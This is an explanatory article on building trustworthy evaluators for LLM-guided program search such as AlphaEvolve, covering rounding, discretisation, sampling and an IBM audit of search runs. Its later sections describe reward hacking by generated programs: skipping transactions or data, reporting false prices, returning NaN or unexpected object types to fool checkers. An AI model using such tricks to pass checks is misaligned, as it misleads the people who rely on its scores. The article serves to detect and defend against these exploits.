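Intervals work badly for conditions that hold exactly. If two circles touch, the interval for the gap between them contains zero however many digits the computer uses. Shrinking the circles slightly creates a real gap that intervals can confirm. Equidistant vertices have no such remedy, because the distances must be exactly equal and intervals can prove only that they differ. *First Order Geometry of Equilateral Small Polygons* (2026), a study of polygons with equal sides, proves equalities with exact algebra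 on expressions in the cosine of a particular angle, and strict inequalities with intervals at 256 binary digits of precision. It uses floating point only for starting values. The polygons in that study did not come from a program search, but a checker for the equidistant-vertices problem would need the same division of methods.

### The kissing number in eleven dimensions

The *kissing number* of a space is the largest number of non-overlapping unit spheres that can all touch one central unit sphere. In the plane it is 6, because six equal coins fit around a seventh. In eleven dimensions the exact number is unknown. Before AlphaEvolve, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593.

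The number of spheres is a poor score for a search, since 592 good positions and one bad one would count as a failure. Georgiev and colleagues instead fixed the number of spheres and had AlphaEvolve propose a direction for each. The evaluator placed the centres at distance 2 from the origin, so that every sphere touched the central one. Each pair of spheres whose centres were a distance d < 2 apart received a penalty of 2 − d. The loss was the sum of these penalties over all 175,528 pairs of the 593 spheres. A loss of zero means that no spheres overlap.

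With floating-point numbers, the search can often get the loss only close to zero. Once the loss was below about 10^-20, the team could use a simple theorem to convert the approximate arrangement into an exact one. Double precision can't represent an overlap that small, because the largest number it can store below 2 is about 2 − 2.2 × 10^-16. Without the theorem, a small loss doesn't prove that an exact arrangement exists. In circle packing, a slight overlap inflates the score slightly, and shrinking the circles removes it. Here the spheres have a fixed size, and if the overlap can't be removed, the claim of 593 spheres is false.

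Novikov and colleagues state the theorem as a lemma about a finite set C of nonzero points in d-dimensional space. The notation |x| means the distance of x from the origin.

**Lemma.** If no two points of C are closer to each other than the largest |x| in C, then the unit spheres centred at the points 2x/|x| form a valid kissing arrangement.

**Proof.** Let x and y be different points of C. By assumption, |x − y|² is at least the larger of |x|² and |y|². Writing x·y for the dot product,

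|x − y|² = |x|² + |y|² − 2x·y,

so 2x·y is at most |x|² + |y|² minus the larger of the two squares. What remains is the smaller square, which is at most |x||y|. Hence 2x·y ≤ |x||y|. The squared distance between the two sphere centres is

|2x/|x| − 2y/|y||² = 8 − 8x·y/(|x||y|) ≥ 8 − 4 = 4.

The centres are at least 2 apart, so the unit spheres don't overlap. Each centre is at distance 2 from the origin, so each sphere touches the central one. ∎

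In three dimensions, the twelve points with one coordinate equal to 0 and the other two equal to 1 or −1 have squared length 2. The closest pairs, such as (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), also have squared distance 2. The lemma therefore gives an arrangement of twelve spheres, which is the maximum in three dimensions.

The 593 points that AlphaEvolve found have whole-number coordinates, so their squared lengths and squared distances are also whole numbers, and a computer can test the lemma's condition without rounding. The division by |x|, which would usually produce irrational numbers, happens only in the proof. The condition is stricter than necessary because it restricts the lengths of the points, although only their directions matter. A set of points that fails the condition may therefore still give a valid arrangement, but any set that meets it is guaranteed to give one.

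### Exact matrix multiplication

A tolerance would be even more dangerous in the search for faster matrix multiplication, where the aim is to write a three-dimensional array as a sum of as few terms of the form u⊗v⊗w as possible. Each entry of u⊗v⊗w is the product of one entry from each of the vectors u, v and w.

Some arrays have approximations that use fewer terms than any exact sum. Let a and b be vectors pointing in different directions, and let

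T = a⊗a⊗b + a⊗b⊗a + b⊗a⊗a.

No exact sum for T has fewer than three terms. But for small ε, the two-term expression

(1/ε)(a + εb)⊗(a + εb)⊗(a + εb) − (1/ε)a⊗a⊗a

equals T plus an error roughly proportional to ε. Expanding the brackets shows why: the two copies of a⊗a⊗a cancel, the products with a single b add up to T, and everything else contains a factor of ε. For any tolerance, however small, some ε passes. As with the clustered vertices, tightening the tolerance only makes the search choose a smaller number. Matrix multiplication has the same problem. For 3×3 matrices, mathematicians know approximate schemes with 20 terms, while the best exact algorithm has 23. An evaluator with a tolerance could report a spectacular improvement that gives no exact algorithm.

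AlphaEvolve's evaluator closes this loophole by rounding every entry to the nearest integer or half-integer, which removes the small multiples of b on which the approximation depends. Rounding also allows an exact check with little computation. The product of three half-integers is a multiple of 1/8, and double precision stores such numbers exactly unless they are enormous. For 4×4 matrices, ordinary floating-point hardware can therefore compare all 4,096 array entries with their required values without rounding error.

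Novikov and colleagues also used the prompt to ask for near-integral solutions, and one evolved program added a penalty for entries far from integers and half-integers. With this approach, AlphaEvolve produced exact algorithms for all 54 matrix sizes tested, improving on the best known multiplication count in 14 cases and matching it in 38. One improvement was a method for 4×4 complex matrices that uses 48 multiplications instead of 49.

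The restriction may have worsened AlphaEvolve's result in one of the two remaining cases. For multiplying a 4×4 matrix by a 4×9 matrix, the best known algorithm uses 104 multiplications and AlphaEvolve's uses 108. The title of the paper presenting the 104-multiplication algorithm asks whether its solution is "irreducibly irrational". If it is, no evaluator that rounds to half-integers could accept it. But AlphaEvolve may have fallen behind for another reason, since its evolved programs often ran out of memory on sizes beyond 5×5.

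### What exactness costs

Exact arithmetic is slow because the numbers keep growing. The 24th power of a number with eight decimal places has 192 decimal places if nothing is rounded. By contrast, a processor multiplies two double-precision numbers with a single instruction, and the result takes up no more space than either input.

Georgiev and colleagues faced this drawback in a problem about Fourier transforms, which describe a function as a mixture of waves. For a function f, let A(f) be the point beyond which f is never negative. Under an uncertainty principle, the product of A(f) and the same quantity for f's Fourier transform cannot fall below some positive constant for a certain class of functions. The constant is unknown, but any suitable function gives an upper bound on it, and a smaller upper bound scores better.

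AlphaEvolve searched among functions of the form p(2πx²)e^(−πx²), where p is a polynomial chosen so that the function equals its own Fourier transform. If the last sign change of p is at t, the upper bound is t/(2π). In one version, AlphaEvolve chose the double roots of p, where its graph touches zero without crossing. The best bound from these runs, 0.321591, came from twelve double roots between 3.6 and 141.4, with the last sign change near t = 2.02.

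Floating point could produce a false score at these double roots. If the graph dipped very slightly below zero near 141.4 instead of just touching it, the last sign change would be there, and the true bound would be a useless 22.5. A floating-point checker could miss the dip and report 0.32. It could also report a crossing where the graph only touches zero. A checker that uses fractions can divide out each double root exactly and look for sign changes in what is left.

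Georgiev and colleagues tried a fast floating-point checker, which they call "leaky", and a slower, more reliable one that used fractions. They don't report how much slower the second checker was. On a related problem, bounding how densely spheres can fill space, they could not define a checker without fractions and extra digits of precision.

The time a slow checker adds depends on how often it runs. In search mode, a candidate may score a million constructions within its time limit. If scoring takes up nearly all of that time and the exact check is a thousand times slower, the candidate can try only a thousand. But the evaluator scores only one object per candidate, the best one found. A designer can let candidates search with the fast check and have the evaluator apply the exact check to the objects they return, or only to those from promising candidates. Some candidates will then waste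 all their computing time on an object that the fast check wrongly accepts, but if every returned object gets the exact check, no false score from rounding enters the population.

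## Finite samples in place of continuous conditions

Suppose an evaluator has to confirm that a function is positive everywhere from 0 to 1, and it checks the function only at 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1. The function (x − 0.505)² − 0.00002 passes because its lowest value at those points is 0.000005, at 0.50 and 0.51. But at 0.505 it equals −0.00002. Using exact fractions wouldn't help, because the computed values were already correct.

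*Discretisation error* comes from replacing a continuous quantity with finitely many values. Unlike rounding, which changes each computed value only slightly, it arises between the points where an evaluator computes values, and it has no limit unless something restricts what a candidate can do there. Integrals can also have this error, because a computer usually estimates an integral by adding up values at sample points, each multiplied by the distance to the next point.

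### Irregular functions and impossible scores

The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues gave to AlphaEvolve, number 6.6 in their list, went wrong in this way. It concerns the *autocorrelation* of a function f, which measures how much f overlaps with a copy of itself shifted by t:

a(t) = ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx.

The task is to find a non-negative f for which a(t) stays large for every shift t from 0 to 1. The score is the smallest a(t) in that range divided by (∫f)², so multiplying f by a constant does not change the score.

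No function can score above 1/2, because the total area under a(t), over all shifts, is (∫f)². Since a(−t) = a(t), the area between −1 and 1 is at least twice the smallest value on [0, 1]. In *Three Convolution Inequalities on the Real Line with Connections to Additive Combinatorics*, Barnard and Steinerberger (2019) lowered this upper bound to about 0.411 and showed that some functions score above 0.37.

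Georgiev and colleagues had not yet thought of search mode, so AlphaEvolve suggested one function per model call. To get more out of each call, they had the evaluator also score thousands of simple transformations of the function. AlphaEvolve could suggest any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the numerical integration and got an impossibly high score. The variants may have made this worse, since they gave each suggestion thousands of chances to line up with the sample points in a way that inflated the score.

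Suppose, for example, that an evaluator estimates integrals from sample points 0.01 apart, starting at 0, and tests the shifts 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995. Let f be 0 outside the interval from 0 to 2 and 100 inside it, except within a billionth of each sample point, where it drops to 1. Nearly all of f's mass then lies between the sample points.

- For ∫f, the evaluator adds up 200 samples of height 1 and gets 2. The true value is almost exactly 200.
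- For a(0.995), it multiplies f at each sample point, which is 1, by f half a step off the grid, which is 100. With 101 such products, it gets 101. The smaller shifts give larger values.
- The score is 101/2², or about 25. The true score is 0.25.

Increasing the height from 100 to a million raises the false score to about 250,000 and leaves the true score at 0.25. A finer grid doesn't prevent this, because a candidate can have its dips at the new sample points.

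The proven ceiling of 0.411 exposes a score of 25, but an exploit that scored 0.40 would have looked like a new record.

### Step functions

Georgiev and colleagues write that if they tried the problem again, they would use search mode and allow only bounded step functions with a fixed step size. A step function is constant on each interval of a grid, so a candidate supplies a list of heights f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on, and cannot vary the function within a step.

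If each step has width h, the integral of f is exactly h times the sum of the heights. For a shift of m whole steps, the autocorrelation is also an exact sum:

a(mh) = h(f₀f_m + f₁f_{m+1} + f₂f_{m+2} + …).

For shifts in between, take t = (m + θ)h with θ between 0 and 1. As x runs through one step, x + t spends a fraction 1 − θ of the time in the step m places further on and the remaining fraction θ in the next one. Therefore

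a((m + θ)h) = (1 − θ) a(mh) + θ a((m + 1)h).

The graph of a(t) is thus a chain of straight segments, each lowest at one of its ends. If 1 is a multiple of h, the smallest value over all shifts from 0 to 1 occurs at a whole number of steps, so the evaluator can find it by checking finitely many shifts.

Three steps of width 1/2 with heights 2, 1 and 2 already make a decent candidate. The autocorrelation is 4.5 at shift 0 and 2 at shifts 1/2 and 1, so its minimum is 2. The integral is 2.5, so the score is 2/2.5² = 0.32. This proves that the best possible score is at least 0.32.

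Restricting the search to step functions loses little, because step functions with small enough steps can approximate any integrable function as closely as needed. A coarse grid may miss good candidates but cannot produce false ones. Georgiev and colleagues don't report a second attempt at Problem 6.6, but the same setup improved the known bounds on several related problems. One is to find how low the peak of a similar overlap integral, the *autoconvolution*, can be for a function on an interval of length 1/2. AlphaEvolve lowered the record from 1.50992 to 1.5032. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), a system that can also train its model during the search, refined AlphaEvolve's function slightly, and *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) reached 1.50286 with a 30,000-step function. In *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026), agents working on a second autocorrelation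 problem built on one another's step functions, using more and more steps.

The evaluator still has to use the right formula between grid points. The score in that second problem includes the integral of the squared autoconvolution, and the autoconvolution is also a chain of straight segments. On a segment of width 1 that rises from 0 to 1, the integral of the square is 1/3, but an evaluator that averages the squares at the two ends gets 1/2. This shortcut never underestimates the integral, and it overestimates most where the graph is jagged, so a search could raise its score by making the function rougher.

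### Straight lines between samples

In another experiment, every object AlphaEvolve submitted was valid, and the false score came entirely from how the evaluator filled the gaps between them. The problem asks how few triangles a large graph can have if it contains a given fraction ρ of all possible edges. Mathematicians already knew the answer for every ρ, which made the problem a good test.

AlphaEvolve had to return 100 graphs (technically, limit objects that represent very large graphs). The evaluator plotted each one as a point, with edge density on the horizontal axis and triangle density on the vertical axis, and joined neighbouring points with straight lines. The score was the area under the lines, and smaller was better. AlphaEvolve soon achieved a score smaller than the area under the true curve.

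The true curve is made of arcs that bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on the same arc runs below it. For example, at edge densities of 1/2 and 2/3, the minimum triangle densities are 0 and 2/9. Halfway between these edge densities, the line is at 0.111 and the true minimum is 0.119. AlphaEvolve had spaced its graphs so that the lines cut off as much area as possible.

Georgiev and colleagues fixed this by bounding how fast the curve can rise. In a graph with n vertices, raising the edge density by Δ means adding about Δn²/2 edges. Each new edge completes at most n triangles, so the number of triangles grows by at most Δn³/2. There are about n³/6 possible triangles, so the triangle density rises by at most 3Δ. Removing edges never creates triangles. Each submitted graph therefore gives an upper bound on the curve, which is a horizontal line to the left of the graph's point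 and a line of slope 3 to the right.

The new score was the area under the lowest of these ceilings, which cannot be smaller than the area under the true curve. With only the two graphs above, the ceiling at the halfway point is 0.222, nearly twice the true value. But if 100 graphs lie on the true curve at evenly spaced densities, the ceiling is never more than about 0.03 too high. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

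### Moving a sofa around a corner

The moving sofa problem is to find the largest flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. In 1992, Gerver found a shape with an area of about 2.2195, and Baek proved in *Optimality of Gerver's Sofa* (2024) that no shape that fits around the corner has a larger area.

For this problem, AlphaEvolve proposed a path as a sequence of shifts and rotations. The evaluator computed the largest sofa that could follow it, for instance by starting with a sofa that filled the whole corridor and removing every part that left the corridor along the path.

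If the evaluator checks only the listed positions, a path with just two positions can produce a false result. In the first, a rectangle 1 wide and 1,000 long lies in one arm of the corridor. In the second, it has turned by 90 degrees and lies in the other arm. It fits in both, so the evaluator returns an area of 1,000, although no such rectangle could get around the corner. Tao calls this artefact "clipping", a word from video games, where objects sometimes pass through walls for the same reason.

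A safety margin prevents it. Suppose that between two listed positions the sofa slides a distance of at most δ in a straight line and turns steadily through an angle of at most θ, in radians. A point at a distance of at most R from the centre of rotation then travels at most δ + Rθ. At any time during the step, the sofa is no more than half a step from one of the two listed positions, so the point is within

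m = (δ + Rθ)/2

of a place where the evaluator has checked it. If the point was at least m from every wall at both positions, it cannot have touched a wall in between. The evaluator therefore keeps only the parts of the sofa that are at least m from the walls at every listed position. In the two-position path, m is far larger than the corridor's width, so nothing remains.

The margin makes the score slightly too low, and smaller steps reduce the loss. Suppose 1,000 equal steps turn the sofa by 90 degrees and slide it a total distance of 2, and no point is more than 2 from the centre. Then δ = 0.002, θ is about 0.00157 and the margin m is about 0.0026. Keeping this far from both walls has, at worst, the same effect as narrowing the corridor to 1 − 2m. The best sofa then shrinks in proportion, so its area is multiplied by (1 − 2m)², a loss of about 1%. To reduce the loss to 0.02%, m has to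 be about 0.00005, which takes roughly 50,000 steps.

Tao says the team's scoring function counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor at all times. With this conservative score, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the area of Gerver's sofa. Since Gerver's sofa is known to be optimal, this shows that the evaluator did not accept an impossible sofa as the winner and that its conservative scoring reduced the area only slightly. On a variant where the sofa must turn both left and right, AlphaEvolve was 1.5% short of the best known shape when the team stopped the experiment.

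The team also tried a three-dimensional corridor with two turns in perpendicular planes. Standard software for intersecting solid shapes was too slow, and its errors accumulated over thousands of intersections, so the team represented the sofa as a cloud of points. They smoothed the path so that each step was very small, and checked rigorously which points stayed inside the corridor throughout. From this they calculated how many small cells of space must have stayed entirely inside. No point in a cubic cell of side c is further than about 0.87c from the centre, so adding that distance to the margin required at the centre is enough to cover the whole cell.

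The resulting sofa has a volume of at least 1.81, and the team estimates the true volume at 1.84. The rigorous method's lower bound is therefore about 1.6% below the estimate. The two best earlier designs have estimated volumes of 1.7391 and 1.7699, so AlphaEvolve's sofa is larger even at its lower bound.

*Certified Geometry and Admissible Motion of Gerver's Sofa* (2026) checks Gerver's own design more strictly. It uses exact fractions to certify that the sofa clears the corridor over the whole continuous range of angles, and it also certifies requirements such as the sofa being in one piece.

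### When sampling is safe

When an evaluator checks only some points, the largest sampled value is never larger than the true maximum, and the smallest is never smaller than the true minimum. Whether this favours a candidate depends on what the search is looking for.

Sampling is safe for Schmeisser's conjecture, which concerns polynomials whose zeros all lie in the unit disc, the set of complex numbers at distance at most 1 from the origin. The conjecture is that every point in the convex hull of the zeros, the smallest convex region containing them, is within distance 1 of a *critical point*, where the polynomial's derivative is zero. To disprove it, a search needs only one such polynomial and one point in the hull that is more than distance 1 from every critical point of the polynomial.

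Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve choose the zeros. The evaluator then tested points on line segments between them, at the midpoint and where the segment divides 2 to 1, and measured how far each was from the critical points. The candidate's score is too low if the evaluator misses the worst point, but finding any point at distance 1.01 would disprove the conjecture regardless of the points skipped, provided that rounding did not cause the excess. AlphaEvolve found no counterexample, which is only weak evidence for the conjecture, partly because the sample could have missed one.

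Positivity, by contrast, can fail at a single skipped point, as in the example at the start of this section, and the candidate then gets credit it should not have. Georgiev and colleagues say positivity became "leaky" when they replaced it with a discrete version.

| Search | What the evaluator samples | Effect of skipping the decisive point |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample to Schmeisser's conjecture | points among the zeros | score too low |
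| Function that must be positive | points on the line | invalid function passes |
| Problem 6.6 | shifts from 0 to 1 | score too high |
| Moving sofa | moments along the path | score too high |

For a condition that must hold everywhere, sampling becomes safe when the evaluator can bound the change between points. Georgiev and colleagues looked for polynomials with coefficients of 1 and −1 whose size on the unit circle never gets very large. If such a polynomial has degree n and its true maximum on the circle is M, a classical inequality says that its size changes by at most nM per unit of distance along the circle. With K evenly spaced sample points, no point on the circle is more than π/K from a sample. If S is the largest sampled size, then M ≤ S + πnM/K, which gives

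M ≤ S/(1 − πn/K).

For degree 100 and 10,000 sample points, the true maximum is at most 3.3% above the sampled maximum. An evaluator that returns this upper limit gives a conservative score. The team used plain samples during the search, then rechecked the results on finer grids.

Polynomials also allow a positivity test that needs no samples. Any polynomial of degree d can be written as a sum of terms s^k(1 − s)^(d−k), each multiplied by a coefficient. The expressions s^k(1 − s)^(d−k) are never negative for s between 0 and 1, so if no coefficient is negative, the polynomial is not negative on that interval. The test can fail for a positive polynomial such as (2s − 1)² + 0.01, which has one negative coefficient. Splitting the interval in half and rewriting this polynomial on each half makes all the coefficients positive, which proves that it is positive on the whole interval.

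Chen and Gu (2026), in *An improved lower bound for the minimum-autocorrelation constant*, used this test on Problem 6.6. Their function is a tall, narrow block followed by a smooth polynomial ramp and a plateau. They used exact fractions on 19 subintervals to prove that its autocorrelation stays above the required level at every shift from 0 to 1. The function scores 0.4103779, within 0.1% of the proven ceiling. A search could use the same test on polynomial candidates, although the test would take longer than computing values on a grid.

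### Letting the candidate choose the grid

The person who writes the evaluator normally fixes the number and spacing of the sample points, but in some experiments Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve choose them. One experiment concerned the Hausdorff–Young inequality, which limits how large the Fourier transform of a function f can be relative to f. The *p-norm*, (∫|f|^p)^(1/p), measures the size of f, and the q-norm measures the size of the transform, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The score is the transform's q-norm divided by the p-norm of f. Mathematicians know the largest possible ratio, and the bell-shaped Gaussian function attains it.

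If the evaluator were careless, a candidate could control the evaluator's error through its choice of grid. Suppose the evaluator computed the transform accurately but estimated the p-norm from f's values at the grid points. A candidate could submit a function with one narrow peak and a coarse grid that missed it. The estimated p-norm would be zero or close to it, and the ratio would be enormous.

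The team's evaluator instead replaced f with a step function on the chosen grid and scored that function. The Fourier transform of a step function has an explicit formula, so the evaluator could compute both norms accurately for the same function. Whatever grid the candidate chooses, the result is the ratio for an actual function, so only errors in the final integration can push it above the true maximum.

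When p = 4/3 and q = 4, a single block scores 0.904, three blocks of equal width with heights 1, 2 and 1 score 0.917, and the Gaussian attains the true maximum of 0.937. A coarse grid lowers a candidate's score, so the search can raise the score by refining the grid as far as its time limit allows. Tao reports that letting AlphaEvolve choose its own grid worked quite well, provided that the score was conservative about the possible discretisation error.

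In its final step, the evaluator computed the transform's norm by numerical integration over a limited range of frequencies. Cutting off the range is harmless because it can only lower the result. But the transform of a wide step function oscillates quickly, and a candidate that can set the width could make it oscillate too fast for a fixed set of integration points to capture accurately. A fully conservative evaluator would subtract a bound on the integration error or add points as the width grows. The runs barely tested this weakness because AlphaEvolve recognised the Hausdorff–Young problem and proposed the Gaussian within two iterations.

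## Programs that score well without doing the task

An evaluator can measure an output without rounding or sampling errors and still not check that the output does the task. For example, a program might choose the order in which a database runs a batch of transactions, and score higher the sooner the batch finishes. If the evaluator times the schedule without counting the transactions in it, the program can raise its score by leaving some out.

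An *invariant* is a condition that every valid output must satisfy. The evaluator here does not check the invariant that the schedule contains every transaction. Such gaps are easy to overlook because the evaluator usually checks other conditions. It may confirm that no transaction appears twice, or that conflicting transactions run in a permitted order. But those conditions concern only the items in the output, so a schedule with a single transaction satisfies them all. To detect an omission, the evaluator has to look for each input in the output.

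In circle packing, every circle adds its radius to the score, so leaving one out usually lowers the score. When the score is a cost, a running time or a worst case, leaving something out usually improves it. In the Heilbronn triangle problem, for example, a program must place a given number of points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. If the evaluator didn't count the points, a program could return just the three corners. The smallest triangle would then be the whole region, which is larger than in any valid answer.

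### Skipped work

Cheng and colleagues argue that computer-systems problems suit program search partly because correctness is easy to check. They give the example of checking that a load balancer schedules all its tasks. Such a check is short, but several evaluators in their benchmark, which later studies reused, did not include one.

One of their tasks, Cloudcast, is to copy a dataset from one cloud region to several others as cheaply as possible. A search found a program that left out parts of the data and cut the cost by 90%. The load-balancing candidate that ignored 97% of the experts also skipped work. *CORAL* (2026), which presents a system of cooperating coding agents, describes a bug in the benchmark's evaluator that would reward this. When an expert had no copies, the evaluator left its load out of the calculation of how evenly the work was spread.

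*CORAL* reports a similar bug in PRISM, a task about placing language models on processors. The evaluator skipped any test case on which the candidate crashed or timed out, so a program that failed on the hard cases was scored on its average over the easy ones. FunSearch's published pseudocode has the same weakness. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a related bug, in which the evaluator never checked the length of the list a candidate returned.

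### Results that the candidate reports

A program can also do the work but misstate the result. A Cloudcast candidate returns a plan made of network links, with a record of each link's properties, including its price. The simulator adds up the prices in those records instead of looking them up in the network it gave the candidate. A candidate that understates the prices can therefore deliver all the data over real links and be charged a fraction of the true cost.

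Counting the delivered data doesn't reveal this exploit. Neither does rerunning the program, because it attaches the same false prices each time. The evaluator has to take only the choice of links from the program and compute everything else from its own data.

The sample code for writing an evaluator in *CORAL* runs the candidate, converts its printed output into a number, and returns that number as the score. If used unchanged, it would give a score of a billion to a program that prints a billion. *CORAL*'s evaluator for a problem about overlapping functions is stricter. It takes the function from the candidate, checks that its values and integral are allowed, and recomputes the score.

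### Outputs of an unexpected type

Some outputs break the scoring code itself. Bäuerle and colleagues learned from Google DeepMind's in-house users that AlphaEvolve candidates sometimes scored highly by returning a type of object the evaluator did not expect, such as the list with a redefined length. Python also lets a class define equality and "less than" for its objects, so an evaluator that compares a candidate's object with the right answer may be running the candidate's own definition of equality.

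Running the candidate in a separate process and accepting only text or plain numbers from it prevents this, because text carries no methods. *CORAL*'s sample code has this protection, but it doesn't check the number it receives.

A candidate program can also fool a checker by returning NaN ("not a number"), the floating-point value for undefined results such as infinity minus infinity. Any test of whether NaN is less than, greater than or equal to something is false. Suppose a circle-packing checker rejects a packing if the distance between two circles' centres is less than the sum of their radii, or if a circle crosses a wall. A candidate could return 26 circles of radius one billion, all with NaN as their coordinates. Every comparison would be false, so the checker would find no violation and report a total radius of 26 billion. Accepting a pair only if the distance is at least the sum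 of the radii prevents this, because that comparison is also false for NaN and the pair is rejected.

### The IBM Research audit

A team at IBM Research has measured how often programs of this sort win. In the autumn of 2026 it published two papers on a set of 600 runs, made up of 40 independent runs of 200 iterations for each combination of five tasks and three search methods. The methods were OpenEvolve; AdaEvolve, which adapts its search as it runs; and EvoX, which also evolves its rule for choosing parents. GPT-5 mini wrote the programs. Three tasks (transaction scheduling, Cloudcast and PRISM) came from Cheng and colleagues' benchmark, and the other two were circle packing and the Heilbronn problem.

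The first paper, by Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion*, set out to compare the methods and came across the exploit in transaction scheduling. Each evaluation there has three workloads of 100 transactions. If the *makespan* is the total time the schedules take, the score is

1,000,000 / (1 + makespan).

The validity check tested only that a schedule was a permutation of the transactions it contained, which is true of any list without repeats. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled just one of the 100 transactions in each of the three workloads, which gave it a makespan of 46 and a score of 21,277. The best complete schedule, from EvoX, had a makespan of 227 and scored 4,386. OpenEvolve's best program, which was harder to spot, completed two workloads, left out about 45 transactions from the third, and scored 4,973.

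Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended with the 3-transaction exploit, so a single run would have had a 5% chance of producing it, and three runs about 15%. Oved and colleagues take this as an argument for doing many runs. The two runs also raised AdaEvolve's average to 4,766, the highest of the three systems, ahead of EvoX at 4,255 and OpenEvolve at 4,229. If both exploits scored about 21,277, AdaEvolve's other 38 runs averaged only about 3,900, the lowest of the three.

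The team kept these programs in its first paper to keep its scores comparable with earlier work. It removed them in the second, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, which tests whether evolution beats the much simpler method of asking the model for thousands of independent programs and keeping the best. For each task, the team generated 8,000 independent programs and gave both methods the same budget of tokens, the units of text in which model use is priced.

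To audit the transaction task and Cloudcast, the team went through each run in order and re-executed a program only if its score was higher than that of the best program that had passed so far. This took about six re-executions per run instead of 200. For each program, they counted the transactions placed or measured the share of the data delivered, and they applied the same code to the independent samples. PRISM's logs already recorded how many requests each program served.

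On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve's best score was 5.06 times that of independent sampling before the audit and 1.02 times after it, so almost all of its advantage had come from programs that did not do the task. OpenEvolve's ratio fell from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX's stayed at 1.04 because all 40 of its winning programs placed every transaction.

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program failed the check | Effect of removing the exploits |
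|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions placed | 3 of 120 | ratio falls from 5.06 to 1.02 |
| Cloudcast | no data sent | 2 of 113 | under 0.1% |
| Cloudcast | false prices | 2 of 113 | ratio falls from 1.08 to 1.05 |
| PRISM | 2% of requests served | 22 of 120 | none, because a gate had already excluded them |
| Circle packing | nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | none |
| Heilbronn | nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | none |

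Even rare failures can distort results. Three runs in 120 were enough to produce the false headline finding on transaction scheduling, because the comparison used the best result. In the worst of those runs, the top 69 programs shared an exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the exploit's score. The team had to drop all three runs because their logs contained no valid program near the top.

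PRISM had by far the most failures, which occurred in 18% of runs. They did no harm because the team required programs to pass a *gate* before being scored, a pass-or-fail check on the share of requests served. Without this check, the winner under each of the three methods would have been a program that ignored nearly all its requests.

The false prices on Cloudcast changed the ratio only slightly but may have changed a ranking. In the first paper, EvoX ranked last on this task with one run and first with 40, the clearest reversal reported there. The second paper found that EvoX's best program had used false prices. Without that program, EvoX was level with AdaEvolve, though at a smaller budget.

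The two geometry tasks served as controls. Their evaluators check the output themselves, and the Heilbronn evaluator rejects any result unless every point is inside the triangle. There were no failures in 120 runs, but a true failure rate of 2.5%, the rate on transaction scheduling, would still produce no failures about one time in 20. The evaluators' code is therefore a better reason to trust them than the absence of failures.

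### Other models and the limits of the audit

The team repeated the three systems tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. All 118 winning transaction programs the team checked placed every transaction, although the evaluator had the same hole. The hole may be harder for Gemini to find, but GPT-5 mini exploited it in only three of 120 runs, and a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. Three Cloudcast winners gave false prices. Evolution's average advantage over sampling was 30% with Gemini and 7% with GPT-5 mini. The team audited both sets of runs in the same way, so the known exploits don't explain the difference.

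Claude Haiku 4.5 was run only on the two geometry tasks, so its results provide little evidence about exploits. They do support the paper's main comparison, since evolution beat sampling by 1–7% on circle packing and 17–26% on Heilbronn, close to the results with GPT-5 mini.

The study covers five tasks, and its main comparison used only about a fifth of the evolutionary logs because the pool of independent samples was too small to match the rest. Seven of the winning Cloudcast programs could not be rerun. The counts in the table are minimums because they cover only each run's best program, not every candidate. The audit also looked only for omitted work and false prices, so it would have missed other kinds of exploits.

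### Gates and partial credit

The obvious repair is to give incomplete outputs the lowest possible score. *CORAL* reported in April 2026, before the IBM papers, that invalid transaction schedules got positive scores, and it added a gate that set those scores to zero. The gate it describes checks that conflicting transactions run in a permitted order. A schedule with one transaction has no conflicts, so a gate that checked only this would let the 3-of-300 program through.

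A gate also discards information about how close a failing program came to passing. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* advises AlphaEvolve users to treat even hard constraints as soft penalties that shrink as a program gets closer to satisfying them. A program that passes four of five tests should score 0.8. Cheng and colleagues likewise prefer to give invalid programs low scores rather than zeros, since those programs may contain useful code.

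A mathematician in Bäuerle and colleagues' study ran into the problem this advice addresses while trying to cut every edge of a shape with as few hyperplanes as possible. The search had stalled because nearly all improvements left the score unchanged. The mathematician asked about partial scores and thought it natural to give credit for cutting most of the edges, but warned that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for missed edges, so that the search could move through incomplete solutions but complete ones would still score higher.

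How high the penalty has to be depends on how much a program can gain by breaking the rule. The transaction scores show what several rules would do with the three programs from the IBM runs:

| Rule for incomplete schedules | 300 of 300 placed | About 255 of 300 | 3 of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4,386 | 4,973 | 21,277 |
| Subtract 10,000 | 4,386 | −5,027 | 11,277 |
| Subtract 100,000 | 4,386 | −95,027 | −78,723 |
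| Multiply by the fraction placed | 4,386 | 4,227 | 213 |
| Set to zero | 4,386 | 0 | 0 |

Google Cloud calls a score of −10,000 or −100,000 an effective penalty against reward hacking. That is right if the number replaces the score and so acts as a gate. If the evaluator subtracts the penalty from the score instead, 10,000 is too small, and the program that places three transactions still wins. Subtracting 100,000 gives the right winner but ranks the two incomplete schedules in the wrong order. The search would then favour emptier schedules among the incomplete ones, so the penalty would not guide it towards complete schedules.

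Multiplying the score by the fraction of transactions placed works much better on the extreme exploit, cutting its score from 21,277 to 213, far below the best complete schedule. But the program that skipped 45 transactions still scores 4,227, which is within 4% of the best complete schedule and nearly equal to an average EvoX run's score.

If c is the fraction placed, m the makespan of the incomplete schedule and M that of the complete one, the incomplete schedule wins when

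(1 + m) / (1 + M) < c.

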